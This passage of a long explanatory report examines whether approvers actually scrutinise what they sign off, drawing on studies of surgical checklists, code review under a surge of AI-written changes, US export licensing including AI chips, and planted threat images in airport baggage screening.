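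### Full checklists and easier operations

Researchers have tried to find out whether the items on a checklist matter by comparing operations where teams completed all of them with operations where teams skipped some. *Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality* (2012), a study by Wilton van Klei and colleagues at a Dutch university hospital, found that the odds of death were 56% lower than before the checklist was introduced when teams completed it, but no lower when they completed only part of it or none. A study of five English hospitals by Erik Mayer and colleagues (2016) also found fewer complications after full completion, but no fewer deaths.

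But teams choose when to complete the list. If a patient is bleeding heavily, the team may cut the introductions short and start operating, and that patient is also more likely to die. Urbach and colleagues cite the Dutch hospital as evidence that teams omit checklists most often for high-risk patients. Researchers can adjust for age, illness and whether the operation was an emergency, but not fully for how worried the team was.

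A fairer estimate counts every patient after the hospital introduced the checklist, however well the team used it. By that measure, the odds of death at the Dutch hospital fell by 15%, after adjustment for risk. Ontario's estimate was a 9% fall, and 15% is well within its margin of error. So the apparent success at the Dutch hospital and the apparent failure in Ontario may reflect a similar modest benefit. Urbach and colleagues also question earlier studies in general because of omitted checklists, but that problem doesn't explain the 2009 results, because Haynes and colleagues enrolled consecutive patients whether or not the team had finished the list.

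### Audits in Alberta

Alberta's hospitals also reported compliance of nearly 100% soon after they introduced the checklist. But auditors sent by the province's health service to watch operations found that teams completed it properly in 41% of them. According to Healthy Debate, the service then repeated the audits every month and gave each hospital its results. Auditors also recorded "good catches", such as a drug allergy the team had overlooked until the checklist prompted someone to mention it. These gave sceptical surgeons examples of the checklist working in their own province. By 2014 the audited rate was above 90%.

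The audits may not explain all of Alberta's success, because surgeons led the programme there, whereas Ontario's ministry imposed its rule. Teams may also do better when they know an auditor is in the room, so the rate on other days could be lower. Alberta had published no figures on deaths or complications. But the Calgary area had recorded four operations on the wrong part of the body in each of three successive years, and John Kortbeek, who helped lead the programme, said there had been none since the checklist was introduced in 2011. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the earlier rate was really four a year. However, Kortbeek had an interest in the programme's success, and no published study had confirmed the figures.

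## When does code review find faults, and when does it only record an approval?

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change to a program and approves it before it takes effect. Reviewers tidy code and learn from it, but they find fewer faults than most programmers expect. They find many more when someone tells them what to look for. AI tools have recently multiplied the amount of code waiting for review. At a company that researchers followed for more than two years, reviewers handled the extra work mostly by approving more changes without comment.

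### From proposal to merge

A programmer edits her own copy of the code and submits the differences as a proposed change, often called a pull request, with a note explaining its purpose. Automated tools run tests and check the style. One or more colleagues read the changed lines and comment on them, and the author replies or submits a new version. When a reviewer is satisfied, they approve the change, often by writing LGTM ("looks good to me"), and the author or the system merges it into the shared code.

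Some companies enforce approval more strictly than others. According to *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), programmers at Google typically needed at least one approval to merge a change, and someone responsible for that part of the code had to agree. Microsoft's review tool let programmers merge their changes without approval.

Firms require a second person to review code both to catch mistakes and to stop anyone from changing a product in secret. Auditors of financial systems look for a similar separation of duties, so that one employee can't both write and release a change to the payroll system. SLSA, a standard for protecting software from tampering, requires two-person review at its highest level for source code. Under that rule, a dishonest employee or an intruder with a stolen account has to deceive or recruit someone else. If the reviewer approves a change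 without examining it, the record still shows a second name, but the approval does little to stop a well-hidden attack.

### What reviewers comment on

Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), watched 17 Microsoft developers and testers at work, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 comments from real reviews. Among both managers and programmers, 44% said the main reason for review was to find defects. But only 14% of the comments concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, and just five comments concerned security. Suggestions for cleaner or more readable code made up 29%. One senior developer had often seen reviewers discuss formatting and miss security problems. Similarly, the board that approved GAO's fake trial had improved only the wording of a form.

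These percentages don't show what share of defects reviewers caught, because the code may have contained few defects and the sample included only discussions with at least two comments, which left out silent approvals. But the interviews give some reason to think reviewers were missing defects. Understanding a change was the hardest part of reviewing, and some interviewees said their colleagues looked for formatting mistakes because those were easy to find.

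Google introduced code review mainly to make programmers write code that others could understand. Sadowski and colleagues analysed about nine million changes from 2014 to 2016. The median change altered 24 lines, had one reviewer and passed in under four hours, and most changes received no comment beyond the approval. All 44 engineers who answered a survey thought code review at Google was valuable, but only two said the comments on their latest change had found a bug.

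Finding a bug in two of 44 reviews may still justify the roughly three hours a week that Google's programmers spent on review. They merged about 20,000 changes every working day, so at that rate review would find about 900 bugs a day. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but review could be worthwhile even if most approvals change nothing. Programmers also learned about code they hadn't written, so a silent approval could still be useful if the reviewer had read the change.

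### Does more review mean fewer faults?

A manager can easily count how many changes went through review. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) tested whether that count predicts quality, measured by the defects fixed in each component, or folder of code, in the six months after release. It covered four releases of three open-source projects. After the researchers allowed for size, earlier defects and other risks, components with a larger share of reviewed changes had significantly fewer defects in only two of the four releases.

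The researchers then measured how much reviewers had participated in components where every change had gone through review. They counted changes that only the author had approved, changes that passed review at more than 200 lines an hour, and changes that nobody had discussed. Components with more undiscussed changes had more defects in all three releases with enough data. In one release of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, their model predicted five extra defects in a component where at least 84% of the changes had only their author's approval.

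In that release, 87% of the defective components had been fully reviewed, but so had 90% of all components. By simple division, 18% of the fully reviewed components had a defect, compared with 23% of the rest. In the next release the gap was much wider, at 11% to 35%. In the statistical model, however, the share of reviewed changes mattered in the first release but not in the second, so whether review appears to matter evidently depends on which other factors the model includes.

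Krutauz, Dey and colleagues confirmed that suspicion in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). They repeated the analysis on the same Qt data and on data from Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review depended on which variables they chose, and models that ignored review explained defects at least as well. Undiscussed changes tended to be in files that already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. McIntosh discussed the results with them and agreed that review measures probably explain little beyond the traditional measures.

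A lack of review comments may therefore be a sign of neglected code rather than the cause of its faults, just as surgical teams may skip a checklist because the patient is already in danger. A manager who demanded more comments might get them without reducing the number of defects. But these results don't show that review is useless. Both projects reviewed nearly everything, so comparing their components can't show what would have happened without review.

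### Telling reviewers what to look for

Experiments can directly measure the share of faults that reviewers catch. In one, researchers hired 30 developers to check a small web application with seven known security flaws. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily better. Developers who reported more real flaws also reported more false ones, so some of the difference in their results probably came from how readily they reported a problem.

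Many reviewers may miss security flaws because they aren't thinking about security. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, most did not at first mention security as a focus of their reviews. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a simple instruction would help. It randomly divided 150 people, most with at least three years' professional experience, into four groups and asked them to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code could write users' private details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

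| Instruction | Participants | Found the leak to the log | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Averaged over both flaws, the instruction alone raised the catch rate from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times as high. (Braz and colleagues describe detection as eight times more likely, but that figure compares odds.) The checklists made no significant difference, even though the short one contained only items relevant to this code. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

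The participants' explanations suggest why the instruction worked only partly. Some who had received no special instruction said they had focused on structure and readability, which a reminder can change. Others hadn't known that MD5 was unsafe, so a reminder wouldn't have been enough. One assumed that someone else would do a separate security assessment, and relying on others in this way can make two approvers worse than one.

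The gain could be smaller at work. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 left before the end, and those who stayed may have been unusually diligent. The instruction was new to them, and it implied that there was something to find. A programmer who sees the same reminder on hundreds of harmless changes may stop noticing it. Looking for security problems probably also takes attention away from other faults.

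Even so, a catch rate of 3% or 21% is a poor defence against someone who hides a flaw on purpose. Mandatory review can still let through accidental flaws too. Chromium OS, the open-source version of Google's laptop operating system, requires review, yet Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) found enough missed security flaws to compare the reviews that missed flaws with those that caught them.

### Size, familiarity and load

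Reviewers seem to do better on code they know. In the Microsoft survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, usually deeper and more likely to reveal subtle defects. These are opinions, but they fit the finding that understanding the code is the hardest part of reviewing it. Google's tool recommends reviewers who have recently edited or reviewed the same files.

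Large changes seem to get less thorough reviews. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers made fewer useful comments, and took longer, as changes grew. In an industry case study described by the trade website CMCrossroads, reviewers caught far fewer defects per line when they had more than 200 lines to review. Part of that drop could be because large changes often include routine code with fewer faults per line. At Google, the average number of comments per change peaked at 12.5 for changes of about 1,250 lines, or about one comment per hundred lines.

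McIntosh and colleagues used a limit of 200 lines an hour, which gives a rough idea of how long careful review takes. At that pace, Google's median change would take about seven minutes to review. A programmer could review several a day without much trouble, but not if everyone began producing several times as much code.

### When AI writes most of the changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged changes per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 changes at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written.

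| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in the median change | 35 | 61 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. Among changes that a person reviewed, the share that passed without a comment rose from a little over half to about 70%.

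By April 2026 the average developer was changing about 12,500 lines of code a month, up from 5,200. At 200 lines an hour, a colleague would need about 63 hours to read them, up from 26. Developers were active on about 15 days a month, so the reading would have taken more than four hours of each active day. Some of those lines were surely trivial, but the company could not have kept its old standard of review without far more reviewers.

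An approval without human comments isn't necessarily a formality. Most approvals at Google had none long before AI wrote much code, and an AI reviewer may already have made the comment that a person would have made. People also didn't simply approve AI-written code without checking it. Changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the same author's other changes of similar size, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Reviewers evidently still examined some changes, but those made up a shrinking share of the total.

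Other organisations show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces. Among "fleet operators" it fell below 30%, though it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

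By June 2026, reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes than they had on changes in early 2024, and 54% fewer on other changes. Reviewers with too much to read may be giving every change less attention. But some of the other changes probably contained AI-written code too, because the researchers could count only AI use that left a trace.

### Why a steady revert rate proves little

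At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts, which undo faulty changes, made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before. One might expect more reverts if weaker review had let many more faults through. The researchers also found that programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature, after allowing for how busy the programmers were. He and colleagues rightly take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they are weak evidence of how well reviewers were doing.

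The share of merged changes that are later reverted can stay level even when reviewers catch fewer of the faults. If 4% of submitted changes are faulty, reviewers catch half of these, and programmers later revert the rest, about 2% of merged changes end up reverted. If better tools then reduce the faulty share to 2.5%, but hurried reviewers catch only a fifth, the revert rate is still about 2%. The rate could also stay level because AI reviewers had successfully replaced the human ones, or because the human ones had never caught many serious faults.

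A revert also depends on someone noticing the fault. Programmers will soon undo a change that crashes the product, but a leak of private details into a log can go unnoticed for years, and badly organised code may never cause a revert. When the number of changes is growing quickly, reverts look rarer than they are, because the company divides the reverts of last month's changes by this month's larger number of changes.

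AI may also have made it easier to repair a faulty change than to undo it. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer was submitting 2.6 times as many bug fixes but only 1.4 times as many reverts. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They also cite studies that found growing complexity and maintenance problems in AI-written code, but an experiment they cite found that later developers had no more trouble with code written with AI help than with code written without it.

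Finally, the number of faults can grow even if the fault rate stays steady. If the company merged three times as many changes and the same share were faulty, three times as many faulty changes would end up in its product.

### A bottleneck or a safeguard?

Programmers disagree about what to do. The sources for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) include posts titled "AI Code Review Is the New Bottleneck" and "AI Didn't Kill Code Review – You Did".

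People who want to relieve the bottleneck can cite longer waits. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written human comment took at least 73 hours from first edit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review, which may be sensible for many of them. Some of the Google engineers who found their reviewers' comments unhelpful had submitted only small configuration changes, where a reviewer has little to find. If automated tests would catch nearly any fault in such a change, human review adds little except delay.

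AI can also help with the part of review that people find hardest. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand a change or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it produce comments on its own. Although 89% of those surveyed said they checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid, the true figure may be lower, because people can overestimate their own diligence, as the medical residents did with teach-back.

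Any automated reviewer can raise false alarms. To limit them, Google let programmers mark comments that its older code-checking programs posted on changes as "Not useful", and it fixed or switched off any checker that collected too many of these marks.

Those who see human review as a safeguard worry instead that an AI reviewer may miss the same things as the AI author. Two copies of one model may be even more alike than two people with the same training. According to He and colleagues, researchers are "only beginning" to evaluate automated reviewers. Human review also familiarizes colleagues with the code, which an automated reviewer would not do even if it caught every bug. Without that familiarity, only the author may understand the code when it fails, or perhaps nobody if an AI agent wrote it.

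A programmer who asks an AI agent for a change and then approves the result herself weakens the protection against tampering, because she is the only person who has handled the code. An intruder who had taken over her account could do the same. An AI reviewer doesn't restore the protection if the author can choose it or alter its instructions. A company that wants a second person's consent therefore has to count the programmer as the author and find someone else to approve the change.

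He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how thoroughly people review, decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer, and track which code people no longer read. That seems a better use of reviewers' limited attention than requiring them to sign off on every change. A reviewer who gets ten changes to the login system and knows to look for security problems will probably catch more serious faults than one who gets a hundred assorted changes and no guidance.

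But someone must first decide which changes are low-risk. If the author or her agent decides, human review depends on the word of the person seeking approval, as it did in GAO's test. A rule based on which files a change touches would be harder to get around, but it would miss a dangerous change in a file that nobody thought to list.

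## Who examines an export before signing for it?

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. When a company wants to sell something that a foreign army could use, it classifies the item, and the buyer states what the item is for. Someone at the company then signs an application, and officials from several departments may review it. In the United States, officials refuse enough of the disputed applications to suggest that some officials examine them closely. But officials depend heavily on what sellers and buyers tell them, and they seldom visit the buyer to check.

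### The company decides first

The State Department licenses most American arms exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter of such goods checks whether BIS's control list covers the product, and whether the destination, buyer or intended use calls for a licence. Exporters often conclude that they don't need one. Nearly 98% of the listed items exported to China in 2020 went without a licence, according to a critical review of BIS by the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024).

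In 2020 two hard drive makers read the same export rule differently. Western Digital stopped selling to the Chinese company Huawei. Seagate believed it needed no licence and kept selling without applying for one, so no official had the chance to refuse. BIS eventually fined Seagate $300 million over more than $1 billion of illegal sales.

An exporter that is unsure can ask BIS to classify the product. Other departments may give advice, but the committee found that they had no way to appeal BIS's answer.

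In an end-use statement, the buyer declares who will use the goods and for what. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, said that export controls are "based entirely on trust" that the buyer won't pass the goods on to someone forbidden to have them. Even a sincere buyer may be unable to keep that promise. The committee notes that Chinese law may require a company to hand technology to the government or army, although American law forbids this.

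### The right to refuse to sign

The person who signs an application to export arms must be an "empowered official" of the company. Under *22 CFR 120.67*, this person must have independent authority to "inquire into any aspect of a proposed export" and to verify that the transaction is legal and the information accurate. The official must also be able to refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse". The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) has the same wording under an older section number and dates the provision to 1993.

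The rule addresses two common reasons that people sign without a real examination. Some can't see the contract, and others have little reason to look for problems because they expect to lose their jobs if they refuse. But the signer's employer still pays her salary and loses the sale if she says no. A company could also comply fully with the rule and still appoint someone who never objects.

There is very little evidence on how empowered officials behave. Licensing statistics cover only applications that reach the government, so they leave out any sale that a company's own official stopped. The definition of an empowered official is part of the arms rules and doesn't protect someone who signs an application to BIS for computer chips.

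### Four departments and a chair

BIS has nine days to initially review an application. It may then refer the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approving it, denying it or returning it without action. BIS must decide the case or send it to the president within 90 days, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The clock stops in a few situations, such as when BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question.

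When the departments disagree, the application goes to a committee, and a department that objects to the result can take it higher.

| Level | Members | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Career officials from the four departments | Usually the chair, who comes from BIS |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries | A majority |
| Export Advisory Review Board | Cabinet members | A majority |
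| President | | The president |

From fiscal year 2017 to 2019, the Operating Committee received 1,042 applications and decided 412 of them without agreement among the departments. In 60 of those decisions, the chair went against the majority. The House committee suspected that Commerce was abusing its position and recommended a majority vote, but its figures don't show whether the chair overruled the others to approve exports or to deny them. *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, an article by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, warned that an earlier proposal to let any one agency's view dominate could politicise decisions.

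A right to escalate is useful only to reviewers who have the facts and enough time. The House committee thought the five-day limit for appealing an Operating Committee decision was too short for a complicated case. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that reviewers also lacked ready access to relevant files, including BIS's reports on whether foreign buyers were reliable. The Energy Department sometimes didn't know that such a report existed. Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial just to start a dispute, because the dispute process gave them more information. Some of the recorded disagreements may therefore have been attempts to get information.

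While looking up old licences as precedents, Defense officials also identified seven from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed to. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five, and said these conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or didn't apply to the transaction. Even if BIS was right, it had issued licences that differed from the ones the other departments had agreed to. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult those departments before removing conditions.

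BIS's licensing and policy branch had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. The number of applications BIS processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023, or from about 114 to 174 per position. Many of the staff also have other duties.

### What the approval figures can mean

Speakers at a House hearing repeatedly cited a 98% approval rate for BIS licences, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *House Panel Whips BIS Mule*. The figure probably leaves out applications that BIS returned without action. The shipping news site MarineLink reported that BIS denied 2% of applications in fiscal 2023. But BIS approved only 85% that year, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

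The table compares that year with three other groups of applications. The China figures come from Shepardson of Reuters, and the arms figures come from Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025). The last row is calculated from the House committee's figures.

| Applications | Approved | Denied or returned | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dual-use, fiscal 2023 | 85% | 15% | 2% |
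| Dual-use for China, fiscal 2022 | 69.9% | 30.1% | Not stated |
| Arms for South Korea, three years | 82% | About 18% | 0.1% |
| Disputed dual-use cases, fiscal 2017–2019 | 62% | 38% | 34% |

A returned application may have been incomplete, or officials may have had doubts that the exporter couldn't answer. Counting every return as a refusal overstates the scrutiny, while ignoring returns understates it. Officials denied a third of the disputed cases, which is better evidence that reviewers examine applications. But fewer than 1% of applications reached the Operating Committee in fiscal 2021, so those denials don't show how carefully anyone read the rest.

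Another explanation for high approval rates, given by BIS's defenders, is that companies rarely apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse. Kendler (2023), then the official in charge of licensing at BIS, made this argument to Congress in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, five days after the House committee released its review. She pointed out that applications for China had fallen by 26.2% between 2021 and 2022. Companies may have been holding back applications they expected BIS to refuse, but the number would also fall if they had less to sell.

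Officials may also approve nearly everything because they are following instructions. The House review criticizes the rules for setting a "general policy of approval" for many sales to Chinese buyers who claimed to be civilian. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* reports that the Commerce Department's inspector general examined 76 of 17,801 approved applications for China and found that none broke the rules. If the sample was random, up to about 4% of the approvals, or some 700, could still have been improper. More importantly, an official can follow the rules and still approve a sale to a buyer who is lying.

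The sharpest dispute concerns the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk. Many face a "presumption of denial", which the House committee said the rules didn't define. Yet between January and March 2022, BIS denied only 8% of applications to supply listed Chinese companies, and approved more than $23 billion in exports to them. Kendler replied that some listed companies face a presumption of denial only for certain items, and that exporters mostly apply to sell them other items.

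The present leaders of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) side with the critics. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 accuses the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" more than 2,100 licences for listed companies, and contrasts this with 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. That is a fall from about 130 a quarter to about five. The fall shows a much stricter policy, but it doesn't show that anyone now examines applications more carefully, because an official can refuse them all without reading them.

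### Visits to the buyer

In an end-use check, officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether it is genuine and what it has done with the goods. BIS completed 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, but only 54 took place before it decided on a licence. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it made roughly one such early check for every 565. The other checks could detect or discourage misuse only after the goods had left.

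Exports are especially hard to check in China. American officials have 180 days after shipment to request a check there, compared with up to five years elsewhere, and the Chinese government must agree. The House committee found that more than 100 days could pass between a request and the visit, which gives a dishonest buyer time to move the goods back. From 2016 to 2021, officials averaged 55 checks a year there, while roughly 4,000 licences were active.

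The State Department reported that foreign parties refused to cooperate with its checks on arms exports in 55 cases in fiscal 2025, up from 32, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. In nine cases, up from one, officials couldn't confirm that the foreign party existed. These cases show why visits are useful, but they can't be used to estimate the overall rate of misuse unless officials chose the places to visit at random.

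Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of problem exports that the licensing system catches. In *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee* (2023), Wolf, who ran BIS's licensing under President Obama, said the agency lacked the resources to properly evaluate whether any of its controls worked. A 2025 law requires BIS to give Congress yearly details of applications to supply certain listed companies, but Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) notes that the public has no right to see them.

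### Britain's licences for Iraq

Approvers may also examine an export, understand it, and approve it even though it violates their government's announced policy. This happened in Britain in the late 1980s, as the judge Sir Richard Scott documented in a 1996 report. The London Review of Books' *Scott Inquiry Report* describes his report in detail.

During the Iran-Iraq War, British guidelines forbade lethal exports to either side. They also forbade new orders for any defence equipment that would "significantly enhance" either side's ability to fight. In December 1988, four months after the ceasefire, three junior ministers agreed to relax the second rule without announcing it. They later returned to a strict policy for Iran, kept the relaxed one for Iraq, and let Parliament believe that nothing had changed.

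British companies wanted to sell Iraq machine tools, which could make car parts or shells. In their applications they described the intended uses vaguely as "engineering", and that seems to have been enough to get a licence. But officials also had intelligence reports from November 1987 with firm evidence that machine tools licensed in 1987 and 1988 were for making munitions. *100 damning criticisms by Scott that MPs must consider today* (Blackhurst, Cooper and Hellier, 1996) lists findings including that ministers approved lathes knowing they would be used to make shells, and that ministers and officials tolerated exporters' use of Jordan to get round the controls.

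The people in charge already knew what the machines were for, so a more attentive official would not have helped. They wanted to protect British trade, including jobs at toolmakers in the West Midlands. The written policy satisfied Parliament while officials followed a different one, which is a clear case of decoupling. Scott even accepted that William Waldegrave, one of the three ministers, sincerely believed the policy hadn't changed.

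Hansard (1996), the record of Parliament, shows that the government disputed part of this. It replied that no British arms or ammunition were found in Iraq after the Gulf War, and that Scott had criticised its secrecy but not its export policy. In March, it still maintained that the guidelines had not changed. That claim is hard to accept, because telexes to British embassies at the time had described "a slight relaxation of our policy".

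The licences would not have revealed any of this. It came out after the government prosecuted executives of Matrix Churchill, a toolmaker, over machines the government had itself approved for export. The trial collapsed in 1992, and Scott then obtained the internal papers.

### Advanced AI chips

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. It has changed the rules several times since. In 2025 it restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, which companies could previously sell to China without a licence. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on some advanced chips, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). BIS had presumed that it would deny licences for these chips, but it now considers each application separately if the exporter meets criteria for security,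 testing and production.

Case-by-case review gives more weight to certifications, the signed assurances from sellers and buyers about where chips will go and who will use them. Little public evidence shows how often officials verify these assurances. BIS's latest annual report covers licensing in 2025, so it can't show how well the new criteria work.

A criminal case shows how certifications could fail. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. One of the three, a Super Micro co-founder, sat on its board. If the charges are true, a certification from one of the Southeast Asian companies would have been worthless, and a senior person at Super Micro would have known it. An honest employee who was free to refuse might still have signed, because the papers named a plausible buyer.

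A buyer can also keep a chip where it promised to and still let someone else use it. The House committee cites reports that iFlytek and SenseTime, two Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, gained access to restricted chips by renting them or using cloud services. An inspector who counted the chips in a data centre would find them all there, so she would also have to check the customer records to catch this kind of misuse.

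The number of cases and the size of the fines are poor measures of how common diversion is. BIS reports that civil penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, but $95 million of the 2025 total came from a single settlement with the software company Cadence.

### What delay costs

BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023 and 62 days in 2025. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) blames the bureau's current leadership for the slowdown and says the Commerce Department has lost about a fifth of its staff. But by BIS's count, the average had already reached 60 days in 2024. BIS also says that 62 days is well within the 90-day limit and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work.

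That average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. In *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), the US-China Business Council, a business lobby, reports that some companies it surveyed had been waiting one to two years for a decision. Such applications don't affect the average until BIS decides them, so the average can look acceptable while the oldest cases remain undecided.

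Scrutiny justifies some delay. In 2022 BIS took about 90 days to process applications for China and 43 for others, which Kendler said was because officials put careful review ahead of speed. China was the riskier destination, so the extra time is consistent with closer examination. But in the first half of 2025, licences to send chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days, twice the fiscal 2023 average for all applications, according to Transport Topics. Those applications probably spent much of that time in a queue.

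Applications took an average of 24 days longer in 2025 than in 2023, which adds up to about 2,000 years of waiting across 30,500 applications. At $1,000 a day, the delay would cost exporters $732 million. Preventing a few dangerous shipments might be worth that much, but only if officials use the extra time to examine applications. Wolf warned that uncertainty about American controls also encourages foreign customers to redesign their products without American parts, and those customers may not come back when licensing speeds up. Most of these costs fall on honest exporters, because smugglers ship without waiting for a licence.

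BIS could publish how long applications wait before an official opens them and how long the review then takes. This would help outsiders distinguish time spent examining an application from time it spent in a queue. Utah's warrant system already records review times.

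## Which measures have kept approvers attentive?

Recording review times can show that approvers have stopped reading, but it doesn't give them a reason to start again. Organisations have tried to keep approvers attentive with planted tests, fewer warnings, outright blocks, written explanations, second signatures and independent professionals. The most promising measures either let someone else see how the approver decided or told the approver what to look for. Second signatures are popular, but there is little evidence that they work.

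### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airport screeners search X-ray images for bombs, guns and knives, which hardly ever appear. To stop screeners from growing used to harmless bags, many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a stored picture of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require the system and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

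The idea has worked in a laboratory. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues broke up long stretches in which targets were rare with short bursts in which targets were common and searchers got feedback on each answer. The searchers then found more of the rare targets. The bursts seem to have made them more willing to report a target, which also tends to produce more false alarms.

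Planted threats also give approvers more reason to look carefully. In the earlier example, a one-minute check raised the chance of catching a bad request by 80 percentage points but was worth only 0.4 minutes to the approver. Suppose her employer adds one planted request to every 100 real ones and makes her spend 100 minutes on retraining whenever she misses one. That adds about 0.8 minutes to the value of each check, for a total of 1.2. This is more than the minute the check takes, so checking is now in her own interest. The employer loses the time spent on retraining and on reviewing about 1% more requests.

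The calculation assumes that she can't tell planted requests from real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic. A screener who learns to recognise the fakes could score well without getting better at finding real bombs.

There is little public evidence from real checkpoints. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) told auditors in 2017 that threat images were an effective "vigilance tool". But *Aviation Security*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had found that airports' results were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software, and that TSA had not analysed them nationally. GAO didn't publish the scores, so outsiders can't check whether screeners improved. A later GAO report, also titled *Aviation Security*, notes that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland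 Security found deficiencies in screeners' performance in 2017. Threat images had evidently not solved the problem by then, though screeners might have done worse without them.

Tests can become unreliable too. TSA runs programmes in which undercover testers try to carry forbidden items through checkpoints. In 2015 the agency decided that the pass rates reported by one programme were probably too high, and it hired a contractor to run independent tests.

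### Fewer and graded drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the system may warn that the drug could interact with another the patient takes. Doctors override most of these alerts. At a Saudi hospital in 2020, they overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*).

An override rate can mislead in the same way as an approval rate. In 60% of the Saudi overrides, doctors gave the reason that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. Those who did were following the alert's advice. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor had already dealt with the problem or the alert wasn't relevant.

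Hospitals can try to rank alerts so that doctors can easily recognise the dangerous ones. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that checked for drug interactions, one of which graded its alerts by severity. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* reports that doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that graded them and 34% at the one that didn't.

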